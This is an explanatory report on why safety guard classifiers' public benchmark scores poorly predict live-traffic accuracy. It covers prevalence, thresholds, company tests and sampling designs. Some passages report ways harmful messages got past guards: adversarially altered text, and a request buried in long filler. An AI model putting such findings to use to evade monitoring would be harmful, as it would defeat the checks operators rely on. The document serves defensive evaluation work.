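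Deliberate attacks change the rankings further. Poly-Guard took unsafe messages that five leading guards had all caught, then added text designed to get them past a guard. Granite Guardian 5B, which has the highest average F1 of the five on ordinary messages, missed 93% of the altered messages, while WildGuard missed 20%. WildGuard's training data included many jailbreaks, so its result may be another case of a guard doing well on a familiar kind of text.

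Choi and colleagues built a test of 2,275 items about finance, medicine and law. Many of the harmful prompts are hard to recognise without specialist knowledge. One asks for "methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations", where a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk. GPT-4o wrote the prompts around technical terms from Wikipedia, and three other language models labelled them. Specialists checked only the financial labels, so the medical and legal results are less certain.

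For prompts, the public ranking held up well. Across seven existing guards, average F1 on six public tests had a rank correlation of 0.88 with F1 on the specialist test. WildGuard came first on both, with 84.2 on the public tests and 84.4 on the specialist one. But ShieldGemma and the original Llama Guard, which were only 1.3 points apart on the public tests (68.4 and 69.7), scored 17.3 and 59.3 on the specialist one.

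The team's own guard, ExpGuard, scored 93.3 on the specialist prompts, almost nine points ahead of WildGuard. Its training data included specialist examples made in much the same way as the test. When Choi and colleagues retrained it without those examples, its score fell to 85.3, less than a point above WildGuard's. Most of its lead on prompts therefore came from training on examples similar to the test, although that training would be useful to a bank whose customers send similar messages.

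For replies, the public ranking predicted the specialist ranking less well, with a rank correlation of 0.58 across eleven existing guards. The stricter Aegis guard rose from eighth place on the public tests to first on the specialist one. WildGuard had the highest public average, but its F1 on medical replies was 62.8. Llama Guard 3 scored 81.9 on those replies, although it was 12 points behind WildGuard on the public tests.

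## What does a leaderboard score say about live traffic?

A deployer can't infer a guard's accuracy on live traffic from its leaderboard score. Harmful messages are usually much rarer in production than in public tests, which lowers precision and F1 even if the guard's error rates stay the same. The error rates also change, because customers' messages differ from test prompts in topic and style, and each company has its own rules.

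There is little direct evidence of how much guards' leaderboard scores differ from their performance on live traffic. Anthropic and Uber have published results from production traffic, but not the same guards' scores on a public leaderboard. Roblox and OpenAI have tested guards on both public datasets and their own, but Roblox's own test isn't player traffic, and OpenAI hasn't published where its test items came from.

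### The same guard at a lower prevalence

Suppose a guard has a recall *r* of 0.85 and a false positive rate (FPR) *f* of 0.05, and a share *p* of all messages is harmful. The guard correctly flags a share *pr* of the messages and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*)*f*. Dividing the counts in the earlier definitions by the total number of messages gives:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

F1 = 2*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f* + *p*)

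Only *p* changes between the rows of this table.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | False alarms per harmful message caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (GuardBench's translated prompts) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 7% (ToxicChat) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.8 |
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 12 |
| 0.05% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 118 |

At a prevalence of 0.5%, a million messages include 5,000 harmful ones. The guard catches 4,250 of them and wrongly flags 49,750 harmless messages. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, the guard's FPR would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4%.

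Published figures for prevalence in real chatbot traffic are scarce. The 7% in ToxicChat comes from visitors to a public demo, who may behave differently from a bank's customers. Anthropic runs classifiers that stop its Claude chatbots from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that the newest version flagged 0.05% of production queries. If it caught 85% of the harmful ones, at most 0.06% of all queries were harmful. That figure covers one narrow group of harms, so the share of messages that break any of a company's rules is probably higher. The 0.5% in the table is an assumed value between these two figures.

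Prevalence can also be much lower for a guard that checks a chatbot's replies than for one that checks prompts to the same chatbot. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 public prompts to seven open chatbots. Just over half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.7% of the 41,944 replies went along with a malicious request, according to a language model judge.

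Screening has the opposite effect. Anthropic's system first runs a classifier that uses little compute on all traffic, then sends about 5.5% of it to one that uses more. If the first classifier forwarded every harmful message, prevalence at the second would be about 18 times as high as in the traffic as a whole. The harmless messages that reach the second classifier are also those that look most suspicious, so its FPR would probably be higher on them than on harmless traffic in general.

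When harmful items are rare, a few extra errors change precision a lot. Oblakov and colleagues scored their guard on the same 945 replies with two versions of their testing software. Only 61 of the replies were harmful. With the second version, the guard raised 15 more false alarms and missed one more harmful reply, and its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.57.

### Error rates change with the messages

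The table above holds recall and FPR fixed, but neither is constant for a given guard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an earlier version of Anthropic's system on two public sets of harmless chemistry questions. The system wrongly flagged 1.5% of those from MMLU and 26% of the harder ones from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. A company that runs a chemistry tutor would need to know which set its students' questions resemble before it could use either figure.

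HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the small guard from Oblakov's team, varied even more.

| Harmless messages | Number | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests in Russian | 4,234 | 1.6% |
| Requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout | About 450 | 26.2% |
| Replies in an English test, Aegis 2.0 | 419 | 19.3% |
| Replies to Russian jailbreak attempts | 71 | 56.3% |

The team held back the last set until the model was final, then used it once. Many of the replies in it stay in character for a role-play scenario but contain nothing harmful. With only 71 replies, the true rate could be from 45% to 67%, but even the low end is far above the rates in the other rows. These are all test sets, and a deployer can't tell from them which rate to expect on live traffic.

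Prompt length can also matter. In a single trial, Oblakov and colleagues hid a harmful request in roughly 80,000 tokens of filler, and the guard labelled it safe. Publicly available safety prompts are mostly short, so a leaderboard is unlikely to reveal this weakness to a company whose customers paste in long documents.

### Roblox's own rules

RobloxGuard-Eval shows how much a company's policy can matter. Nandwana and colleagues built it from 2,872 pairs of prompts and replies that Roblox staff produced by attacking a chatbot. A label counted only if at least two of the three policy experts agreed, and 892 pairs (31%) are harmful. The set tests the company's platform rules and is not a sample of what players write.

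The public column in this table averages F1 over five tests of replies: Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, HarmBench, SafeRLHF and WildGuardTest.

| Guard | Public reply tests | RobloxGuard-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 81.9 | 79.6 |
| BingoGuard 8B | 81.0 | 25.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 79.2 | 55.5 |
| WildGuard | 78.7 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 77.4 | 66.3 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 75.5 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.8 | 3.5 |

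BingoGuard scores within a point of Roblox's guard on the public tests but 54 points behind it on Roblox's own test. On that test, four of the seven guards score below 47, the F1 a guard would get by flagging everything. Among the six guards that Roblox didn't build, the rank correlation between public-test scores and Roblox-test scores is 0.49, which is too weak to establish anything with six guards.

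Missing categories explain part of the fall. A third of the harmful pairs concern political figures, sensitive real-world events, profanity or attempts to lead users off the platform, all of which a general safety policy may allow. But an F1 of 3.5 means that Llama Guard 3 caught at most about 51 of the 892 harmful pairs, even assuming it flagged every harmless one, so it must also have missed most of the 299 pairs about terrorism, hate speech or illegal goods. Roblox may define those categories more strictly because many of its users are children. The rival guards' instructions may also have affected their scores, but the paper doesn't specify which policy text they received.

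Roblox Guard's lead comes mostly from training on the company's rules. Nandwana's team gave a language model the Roblox policy document and had it write adversarial prompts for each category. Without the resulting synthetic examples, the guard's F1 fell from 79.6 to 20.3 on RobloxGuard-Eval, but by only 2 points on BeaverTails and about 4 on ToxicChat. Scores on those two public tests alone would have shown little difference between a guard that works under Roblox's policy and one that doesn't.

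Mishra and colleagues found something similar with a different definition of harm. They counted an exchange as harmful only if the chatbot went along with a malicious request. As released, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.17 and a recall of 0.45 on their test. Fine-tuning on examples with the new labels raised these to 0.75 and 0.88. But the training and test prompts came from the same four public collections, so some of that gain probably comes from training on the same sources.

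### OpenAI's internal test

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are open guards that take a policy written by the deployer as input and reason about whether a message breaks it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with other models on one internal test and two public ones. In the internal test, a model is given several policies at once, and an item counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every policy.

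| Model | Internal test, all policies right | OpenAI's moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal guard) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

If the test used ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would get all ten right for 46.3% of items. We therefore can't conclude that the guards lose 35 points on OpenAI's own data.

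The same arithmetic applies to leads between models. The larger safeguard model beats gpt-oss-120b, the model it started from, by 13.8 points on the internal test and by about 2.5 on each public test. With ten policies, 13.8 points would mean a lead of about 3 points per policy, close to the public result. With five, it would mean about 6. OpenAI hasn't published the number of policies, so we can't tell whether the model's advantage is larger on the internal test than on the public ones.

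The order of the models is easier to compare. gpt-5-thinking is second on ToxicChat, 0.3 points behind Safety Reasoner, but fourth on the internal test, where it trails by 9 points. This is modest evidence that ToxicChat is a poor guide to performance under OpenAI's policies. The report doesn't give the number, source or labellers of the internal test items, so they may not be production messages. It also includes Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations meant to resemble production data, but OpenAI uses that set to test the models as chatbots rather than as guards.

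A company's policy can also change after the test. OpenAI had to adapt one of its current policies to score models on its 2022 moderation set. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company often launches a new model with stricter rules and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in production. When the policy changes, a guard's verdict on the same message can go from right to wrong even if the guard and the traffic stay the same.

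### Why a public threshold may be in the wrong place

Lower prevalence changes the meaning of a guard's score. Suppose that on a test where 61% of items are harmful, the scores are accurate probabilities, so that half of the messages with a score of 0.5 are harmful. If harmful and harmless messages otherwise look the same in live traffic, then for any given score:

live odds of harm = test odds × [*p*(live) / (1 − *p*(live))] / [*p*(test) / (1 − *p*(test))]

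If 0.5% of live messages are harmful, the odds that a message with a given score is harmful fall to 0.0032 times their test value. About 0.3% of live messages with a score of 0.5 would be harmful. To flag only messages that are more likely harmful than not, a deployer would need a threshold of about 0.997.

This correction works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. *Poly-Guard* notes that there is no clear evidence of this for guards such as Llama Guard and Granite Guardian. The correction also can't account for live messages that look different from the test items.

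A threshold that works well on average across several datasets can still be a poor choice for part of one. Oblakov and colleagues found that the best single threshold across their three development sets was 0.532, which improved the average result by less than 0.001 over the default of 0.5. But for the replies in one of those sets, a different threshold raised macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe items) by 0.061. The team advises operators with substantial English traffic to calibrate the guard on their own data.

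Real conversations from elsewhere can provide a better starting point. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two Anthropic systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In their first week in production, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. Both live rates were within a factor of three of the WildChat rate, but they differed from each other almost twofold. The systems protected different Claude models, so differences between their users may explain some of the gap.

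A third system refused 0.036% in production. Its second stage was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, but in production it received only messages that the first stage had already flagged. This lowers the refusal rate even if the traffic is exactly like WildChat.

### How two guards can swap places

A small false positive rate can matter more than a large difference in recall. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a guard that Uber uses to keep customer-facing AI agents within their intended jobs. To choose its language model, they tested several on one production agent, with attacks and with legitimate queries selected to represent its traffic. The first two rows below are their results, and the rest are calculated from the formulas above.

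| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on attacks | 93% | 85% |
| FPR on randomly sampled legitimate queries | 7% | 1% |
| F1 if 61% of messages were harmful | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| F1 if 0.5% were harmful | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Precision if 0.5% were harmful | 0.06 | 0.30 |

A leaderboard with the same prevalence as GuardBench would rank Qwen3-8B first. Uber chose the other model, which blocked far fewer legitimate queries and was faster. Pal and colleagues don't give the number of queries in each set, so the exact rates are uncertain, but only a large error would reverse a sevenfold difference in false alarms.

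Near-ties on F1 can hide differences like this. In *Exstill* (2026), Polyglot-DC2-Guard came within one F1 point of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on both prompts and replies, in English and in five other languages. But on one of the paper's measures of false alarms, it flagged 9.8% of messages, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate. If those rates held in traffic with a prevalence of 0.5%, Qwen3Guard would raise at least 97,000 more false alarms per million messages.

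Adjusting the thresholds doesn't always restore the leaderboard ranking. Suppose guard A gives most harmful messages fairly high scores, while guard B gives half of them very high scores and most of the rest low ones. At a false positive rate of 2%, A catches 90% of harmful messages and B catches 60%. At 0.1%, A's threshold has to rise above the scores of most harmful messages, so it catches only 10%, while B still catches 50%. A company that can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand harmless messages should choose B.

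AUROC hardly reflects this difference, because FPRs below 0.1% can contribute at most 0.001 to the total area. A guard could catch no harmful messages in that range and still have an AUROC of 0.999.

### What operators have measured in production

The table separates measurements on live traffic from company tests.

| Operator | Data | Live traffic? | Who labelled it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
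| Anthropic, 2025 | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | Yes | No harm labels; counts refusals | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 queries | Yes | No harm labels; counts flags | 0.05% flagged |
| Uber, 2026 | Production messages, number unpublished | Yes | A language model, with independent review of disagreements and some agreements | Under 1% false blocks, under 2% false allows |
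| Roblox, 2025 | 2,872 pairs from staff attacks | No | Three policy experts | F1 from 3.5 to 79.6 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Internal set, size unpublished | Unknown | Unpublished | 46.3% fully correct for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |

Anthropic's 2025 result is the closest to a direct comparison between public and live data. The system that wrongly flagged 1.5% and 26% of harmless chemistry questions added refusals in 0.38% of ordinary conversations, about 19 of the 5,000. A forecast based on the chemistry results would have been 4 to 70 times too high. Chemistry is the hardest subject for this guard to judge and is presumably rare in Claude's traffic, so the public test exaggerated the problem for most users, though it may have been about right for chemists.

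The newer system ran on live traffic without blocking anything from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, so its false positive rate was at most about 0.05%, even if every flag was a mistake. The flag rate doesn't measure recall, because a guard that missed every attack could have the same rate. Anthropic tested recall separately by paying people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that Cunningham and colleagues classed as high-risk.

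Uber's figures are the only ones here that cover both kinds of error in production. They are better than the guard's results on PAGE, Uber's synthetic test of 2,180 messages, where it wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages and allowed 4.7% of those it should have blocked. Those rates exclude messages that mix a legitimate request with a forbidden one. PAGE covers invented assistants for office work, Slack, banking and travel, so the two sets of figures come from different agents as well as different messages.

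The PAGE test probably made the guard look worse because the developers deliberately wrote difficult cases, such as sensible requests addressed to the wrong assistant. Most guards scored lower on Roblox's test, while Uber's live traffic seems to have been easier than its test. Deployers therefore can't adjust a public score by a standard amount.

Uber's paper gives no sample size for its production rates, and its positive class includes harmless requests outside an agent's job, so the rates don't measure harm detection alone. Reviewers checked the messages on which the guard and the language model judge disagreed, but only a sample of those on which they agreed. If both models tend to miss the same attacks, the false-allow rate could be too low. The system also rejects 2.1% of production prompts without classifying them because they exceed the guard's length limit. That share is larger than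 the published false-block rate, so the rate probably leaves out most of these rejections.

Even rates this low don't guarantee that most blocks are correct. Suppose a guard wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable messages and wrongly allows 2% of those it should block. If 0.5% of all messages should be blocked, only 33% of its blocks are correct. If 5% should be blocked, which may be more realistic once off-topic requests count, 84% are correct. Uber doesn't publish the percentage of messages that should be blocked, so the proportion of its blocks that are wrong is unknown, and its customers' chance of facing a wrongful block is known only to be under 1%.

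### Why operators publish so little

Some companies withhold details about live traffic, citing legal or regulatory limits. *SIRF* (2026), which describes a content moderation model in industrial use, reports relative improvements from two deployments that ran for several months. It omits traffic volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals "for compliance", and bases its numerical claims on offline tests.

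Privacy restricts what a company can keep as well as what it can share. Uber leaves raw messages out of its routine metrics. It redacts or minimises the samples it keeps for debugging and deletes them after a set period. Outside researchers therefore can't rerun a rival guard on the same traffic. Publishing exact thresholds could also help attackers, although none of these papers gives that as its reason.

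Many developers have only a synthetic test to report. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) measured a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 for a rule-based guardrail on a small test set that the guardrail's developers wrote and labelled. The paper warns against reading these figures as production rates without a separate sample of ordinary traffic.

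Labelling such a sample is expensive because harmful messages are rare. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a company would have to label about 20,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100 harmful ones, and an estimated recall of 85% would still have a margin of error of about 7 points. Block rates are free to collect, but as Pal and colleagues point out, they aren't error rates, and someone has to establish which decisions were correct. Reviewing only the flagged messages gives precision but not recall.

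## How should a guard be tested before deployment?

Deployers should test a guard on a labelled sample of their own traffic, at a threshold chosen beforehand, and keep part of that sample for a single final check. Better public tests can help them decide which guards to try. The usual improvements to public tests each remove some score inflation, but none shows how a guard will handle a particular company's messages.

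### Hidden test sets

A developer can't train on test items that only the benchmark's maintainers have seen. Lakera publishes the scoring code and results for its prompt injection test, PINT, but not the inputs, and researchers who want access have to contact the company. Lakera has also promised never to train its own product, Lakera Guard, directly on any of the inputs.

That promise still allows training on data from the same source as the benchmark. Some of PINT's attacks come from Lakera's own database of prompt injections. If the company trains Lakera Guard on other entries in that database, its product has an advantage that rivals can't match. Outsiders have no way to check whether the company does this.

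AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit industry consortium MLCommons, tests chatbots rather than guards, but it shows how to run a hidden test on a larger scale. Suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, according to *Robust Assessment Standard*, and MLCommons split them into a public practice set and a hidden official set. Each set has 12,000 prompts per language, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*. Developers can practise freely, but they may publish only official results under the MLCommons name. Because both sets come from the same suppliers, training on the practice prompts could still raise an official score.

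MLCommons also hides its evaluator, a group of models that decides whether each reply breaks the rules. A guard model does the same job, so a developer with a copy of the evaluator could run it on a chatbot's replies and block exactly those the test would count as violations. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) rate the severity of this problem at 0.9 out of 1. They rate unlimited reruns of a benchmark at 0.8 and estimate that restricting reruns makes that problem 70% less likely. These figures are expert judgments rather than measurements.

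Hidden prompts can leak during the test itself. An evaluator can run a downloadable guard on her own computer, but she has to send every prompt to the vendor if the guard is only available as an online service. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep the prompts hidden from the vendor using a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it runs. Both parties check the fingerprint, upload the model and the prompts in encrypted form, and approve the code before it runs.

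In the pilot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states flatly that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. But according to the technical paper, the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, because they couldn't inspect all of its code and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. The same method could protect a hidden test of an online guard.

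Keeping a benchmark secret makes its errors harder to find. Readers of Young's study could see that it seemed to label a customer's plea for a late refund as harmful, but nobody outside Lakera can check PINT for such labels. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend hiding the questions and answers but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. They use the SAT, the American college admissions test, as an example. Its owner keeps live questions secret but publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades. The equivalent for a guard test would be a study of how well scores predict errors on live traffic.

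### Refreshed test sets

Replacing test items limits the damage when old ones leak. According to Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, the company has a mechanism for making new versions of PINT if developers start to overfit to it. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes a more detailed plan for AILuminate. The consortium will replace prompts when they stop distinguishing between systems, for example because nearly every chatbot handles them well. After each change, it will recheck the balance of difficulty and of the 12 hazard categories, then commission prompts to fill any gaps. Each prompt will have a record of who wrote it, when, how and why.

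Knowing when a prompt was written is useful because a prompt written after a developer has finished collecting training data can't have leaked into that data. Guards trained later could still have seen the prompt, and a guard trained on the same writers' earlier work may have an advantage on their new prompts.

Matching new prompts to old ones on difficulty can also hide the problem that the refresh is meant to reveal. Suppose guards classify 90% of the old prompts correctly, partly because they trained on data from the same source. If the benchmark's owner selects new prompts that those guards also classify correctly 90% of the time, the scores will stay the same only because the new prompts are easier. It is safer to match on human ratings of difficulty, or on the results of guards that haven't trained on data from that source.

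A company can refresh its own tests with live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a production guard whose developers set aside at least 30 examples of each new threat for updating the guard before they drew a test set. They also tracked six public benchmarks to see whether each update had damaged the guard's general performance. Old benchmarks are useful for this because a sudden drop in the score can reveal a fault even if the score itself is inflated.

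### What developers should disclose

A guard's developer should list its training datasets and splits, give their overlap with each test set, and report separate averages for familiar and unfamiliar tests. Such disclosure was rare among general language models in 2024. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman et al., 2024) found adequate information on overlap for only nine of 30 models. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an overlap analysis.

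Leaderboards can ask which datasets a model was trained on. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes a leaderboard for embedding models where each entry can list the model's training datasets, down to the split. The leaderboard also shows a zero-shot score, which reflects how much of the benchmark is absent from that list.

Among guard developers, Oblakov and colleagues come close to full disclosure by reporting overlap rates alongside their main results. However, they calculated the 3.2% overlap rate for ToxicChat on a release with 10,166 messages, while their scores use a set of 5,083. Their only count of training examples by source comes from an earlier version of the data, so even a careful developer may not know exactly what went into a guard.

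Separate averages can also mislead, because different tests are familiar to different guards. ToxicChat is familiar to GuardReasoner but not to Roblox Guard, so their averages on "unfamiliar" tests would cover different datasets. A fair comparison uses only tests that are unfamiliar to both guards and share no prompts with either guard's training data.

Disclosed overlap also doesn't show how much a score is inflated. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) measured how far embedding models' scores fell when the test texts were altered. On English datasets, scores fell by an average of 0.49 points less for models known to have trained on the dataset than for models with no known overlap. Training on the dataset may still inflate scores, since an altered text may keep the topic and labelling rules that a model has learned.

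### One threshold for every dataset

Choosing a different threshold for each test set makes a guard look better than it would perform in use, because live messages don't arrive sorted by dataset. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, avoid this in the headline results for their company's attack detector, Gate, by using one threshold on all 16 public datasets. They chose the threshold that gives the highest F1 with a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 1%. Recall at that threshold is 95.4%. If 0.5% of messages were attacks, that recall and a 1% FPR would mean about two false alarms for every attack caught.

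Goehausen and Sousa's results also show how much choosing a separate threshold for a dataset can raise a guard's score. On BIPIA, a set of hidden injections, Gate's F1 was 80.2% at the shared threshold and 91.9% at one chosen for that dataset. They use the higher figure to compare Gate with a rival at the same false positive rate, and acknowledge that choosing a threshold using the same items being scored overstates the result.

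A shared threshold doesn't remove the effects of same-source training. Gate's headline test shuffles all 16 datasets together, so the detector trains on part of every dataset it is tested on. F1 also doesn't determine the threshold very precisely. In five rounds of testing, the best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. A deployer would do better to decide how many false alarms it can tolerate and set the threshold from that.

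Some guards read a chatbot's internal activations, and their thresholds need rechecking whenever the chatbot changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), further training the chatbot on SafeRLHF harmed guard performance at a fixed threshold more than general training did, at all three amounts of training tested.

### Leave-one-dataset-out tests for guard developers

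A company that trains its own guard can use leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing to check whether its training method works on new sources. In each round, it should choose the threshold using only the training datasets and report recall and FPR separately for each dataset left out.

The company should leave out related datasets together, as Fomin did with two sets of password attacks. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF are also related. Goehausen and Sousa's detector was also tested with near-duplicate messages kept on the same side of the training–test split. This prevents copies from appearing on both sides, but only leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing removes the rest of a familiar source.

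LODO requires a training run for every group of datasets, which takes a lot of compute for large models. It also evaluates the training method rather than the released guard, which will normally train on all the datasets. If the company has labelled some of its own traffic, it can include that as another dataset. The round that leaves it out shows how well public data alone prepares a guard for the company's messages.

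### A reserved set, scored once

The results for HiveTraceGuard-Pro show why a developer should keep one test set out of development. Oblakov and colleagues used three sets to decide which changes to keep, and didn't record how often they used each one. They scored a fourth set, of 156 Russian dialogues, only once, after freezing the model. The 56.3% false positive rate mentioned earlier comes from this set. The table compares the guard's errors on chatbot replies in the fourth set with those on two of the development sets.

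| Set | Harmless replies flagged | FPR (95% interval) | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian robustness set, used in development | 38 of 884 | 0.043 (0.031–0.058) | 18% |
| Aegis 2.0, used in development | 81 of 419 | 0.193 (0.158–0.234) | 19% |
| Reserved set | 40 of 71 | 0.563 (0.448–0.673) | 22% |

A change in content probably explains much of the rise, since the reserved replies continue role-plays that users had started as jailbreaks. The guard flagged 22 of the 40 harmless refusals and 18 of the 31 harmless replies that went along with the user, so it seems to have reacted to the role-play itself. Its training data included 600 synthetic role-play replies, some of them harmless, but it still made these errors.

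Overfitting to the development sets could have contributed, but it doesn't explain why the share of harmful replies that the guard missed hardly changed. On the users' prompts, the guard missed 9% of the attacks, compared with 11% and 21% of the harmful prompts in the two development sets. Oblakov and colleagues treat the reserved set as a stress test because its content is different, so they can't isolate the effect of repeated selection.

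The testing software also gave the guard each reply on its own, as if a user had written it. A deployed guard would see the conversation, so its error rate on such replies could differ. The team used the same procedure for all three sets, so the procedure alone can't explain the gap.

The team can use the reserved set for this purpose only once. If the team adds role-play examples to the training data and tests the new guard on the same 71 replies, the set becomes a fourth development set.

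### How to sample private traffic

If 0.5% of messages are harmful, a deployer would have to label about 20,000 random messages to find 100 harmful ones. It can label fewer by sampling more heavily from messages to which the guard gives high scores, then weighting the results to match the whole traffic.

Suppose a company receives a million messages in a month. It runs the guard on all of them without blocking anything, sorts them into three bands by score, and draws a random sample from each band. Reviewers label the sampled messages under the company's own rules, without seeing the scores. The company then weights each labelled message by the size of its band divided by the number of messages labelled in that band.

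| Band | Messages | Labelled | Weight | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Just below the threshold | 80,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| Low scores | 900,000 | 4,500 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 7,500 | | 221 | 5,000 |

The estimates follow from the last column:

recall = 4,000 / 5,000 = 80%

precision = 4,000 / 20,000 = 20%

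FPR = 16,000 / 995,000 = 1.6%

Without the weights, recall would seem to be 200 / 221, or 90%, because the sample heavily overrepresents flagged messages. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 4.4 points. A simple random sample would need about 16,500 labels to achieve the same standard error, more than twice as many as this sample.

The low band makes the estimate uncertain, because its one harmful message represents 200. If the reviewers had found none, the recall estimate would be 83%, and if they had found three, it would be 74%. The company therefore can't skip this band, even though labelling it is tedious and almost all its messages are harmless. Using a second guard to define the bands can help, because that guard may give high scores to harmful messages that the first one missed. The method also works for a guard that gives only verdicts, as long as another guard supplies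 the scores.

Labelling only the first band would give the guard's precision but not its recall. The reviewers would still estimate that the guard had caught 4,000 harmful messages. If it had missed none, its recall would be 100%, and if it had missed another 4,000, its recall would be 50%. The flagged messages would look the same in both cases, because the guard didn't flag any of the messages it missed.

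### Comparing two guards

A company choosing between two guards needs to label only the messages on which they disagree. When the guards give the same verdict, both are right or both are wrong, so those messages don't affect which guard makes fewer errors.

Suppose guards A and B process the same million messages. A alone flags 18,000 and B alone flags 12,000. Reviewers label a random tenth of each group.

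| Group | Messages | Labelled | Harmful found | Estimated harmful | Estimated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A flags | 18,000 | 1,800 | 60 | 600 | 17,400 |
| Only B flags | 12,000 | 1,200 | 30 | 300 | 11,700 |

A catches about 300 more harmful messages than B, with a margin of error of about 180, and raises about 5,700 more false alarms. The company has to decide whether catching one more harmful message is worth 19 more false alarms.

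The choice between two guards is simpler if the company first sets their thresholds so that both flag the same number of messages, which requires no labels. The guard that catches more harmful messages then also raises fewer false alarms.

Disagreements between two guards can't show how good either one is, since both may miss the same attacks. Also reviewing some cases where they agree, as Pal and colleagues do at Uber, can reveal these shared errors. The language model they compare with Uber's guard gives its verdict without seeing the guard's.

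### Privacy limits and reuse

Privacy rules may prevent reviewers from reading messages, or require a company to delete them within weeks. If the company runs all the candidate guards on live traffic at the same time, it can save their scores and have the sampled messages labelled before it must delete them. It can then use the saved scores and labels to evaluate other thresholds, but it can't test a new guard on the deleted messages. It should run the guards before redacting names and addresses, since redaction may change a verdict. If some customers refuse to let anyone review their messages, the results may not apply to them.

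Software may eventually do some of this checking without a person reading the messages. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains models to predict when a guard is wrong, and tests them on datasets they haven't seen. Two of its three methods did better on 11 of 13 datasets than assuming the guard is always right. The benefit generally shrank as the guard's accuracy rose, so the approach may add least where a company has already chosen a good guard. The company would also need to check the approach against some human labels from its own traffic.

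A company that uses its private test set for every decision will overfit to it, as with any other benchmark. The risk is greater than with a large public test because a private set usually contains few harmful messages. If ten versions of a guard all have a true recall of 85% and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 90% on a set with 100 harmful messages.

To limit overfitting, the company should divide its labelled messages into a development set for everyday choices and a reserved set for the final check, and record every use of the reserved set. Splitting individual messages at random isn't enough, because an attacker may send hundreds of versions of the same prompt. Pal and colleagues keep related conversations, near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign in the same set, and limit how many examples can come from any one source. After a reserved set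 has influenced a decision, the company can move it to the development set and draw a new one from recent traffic.
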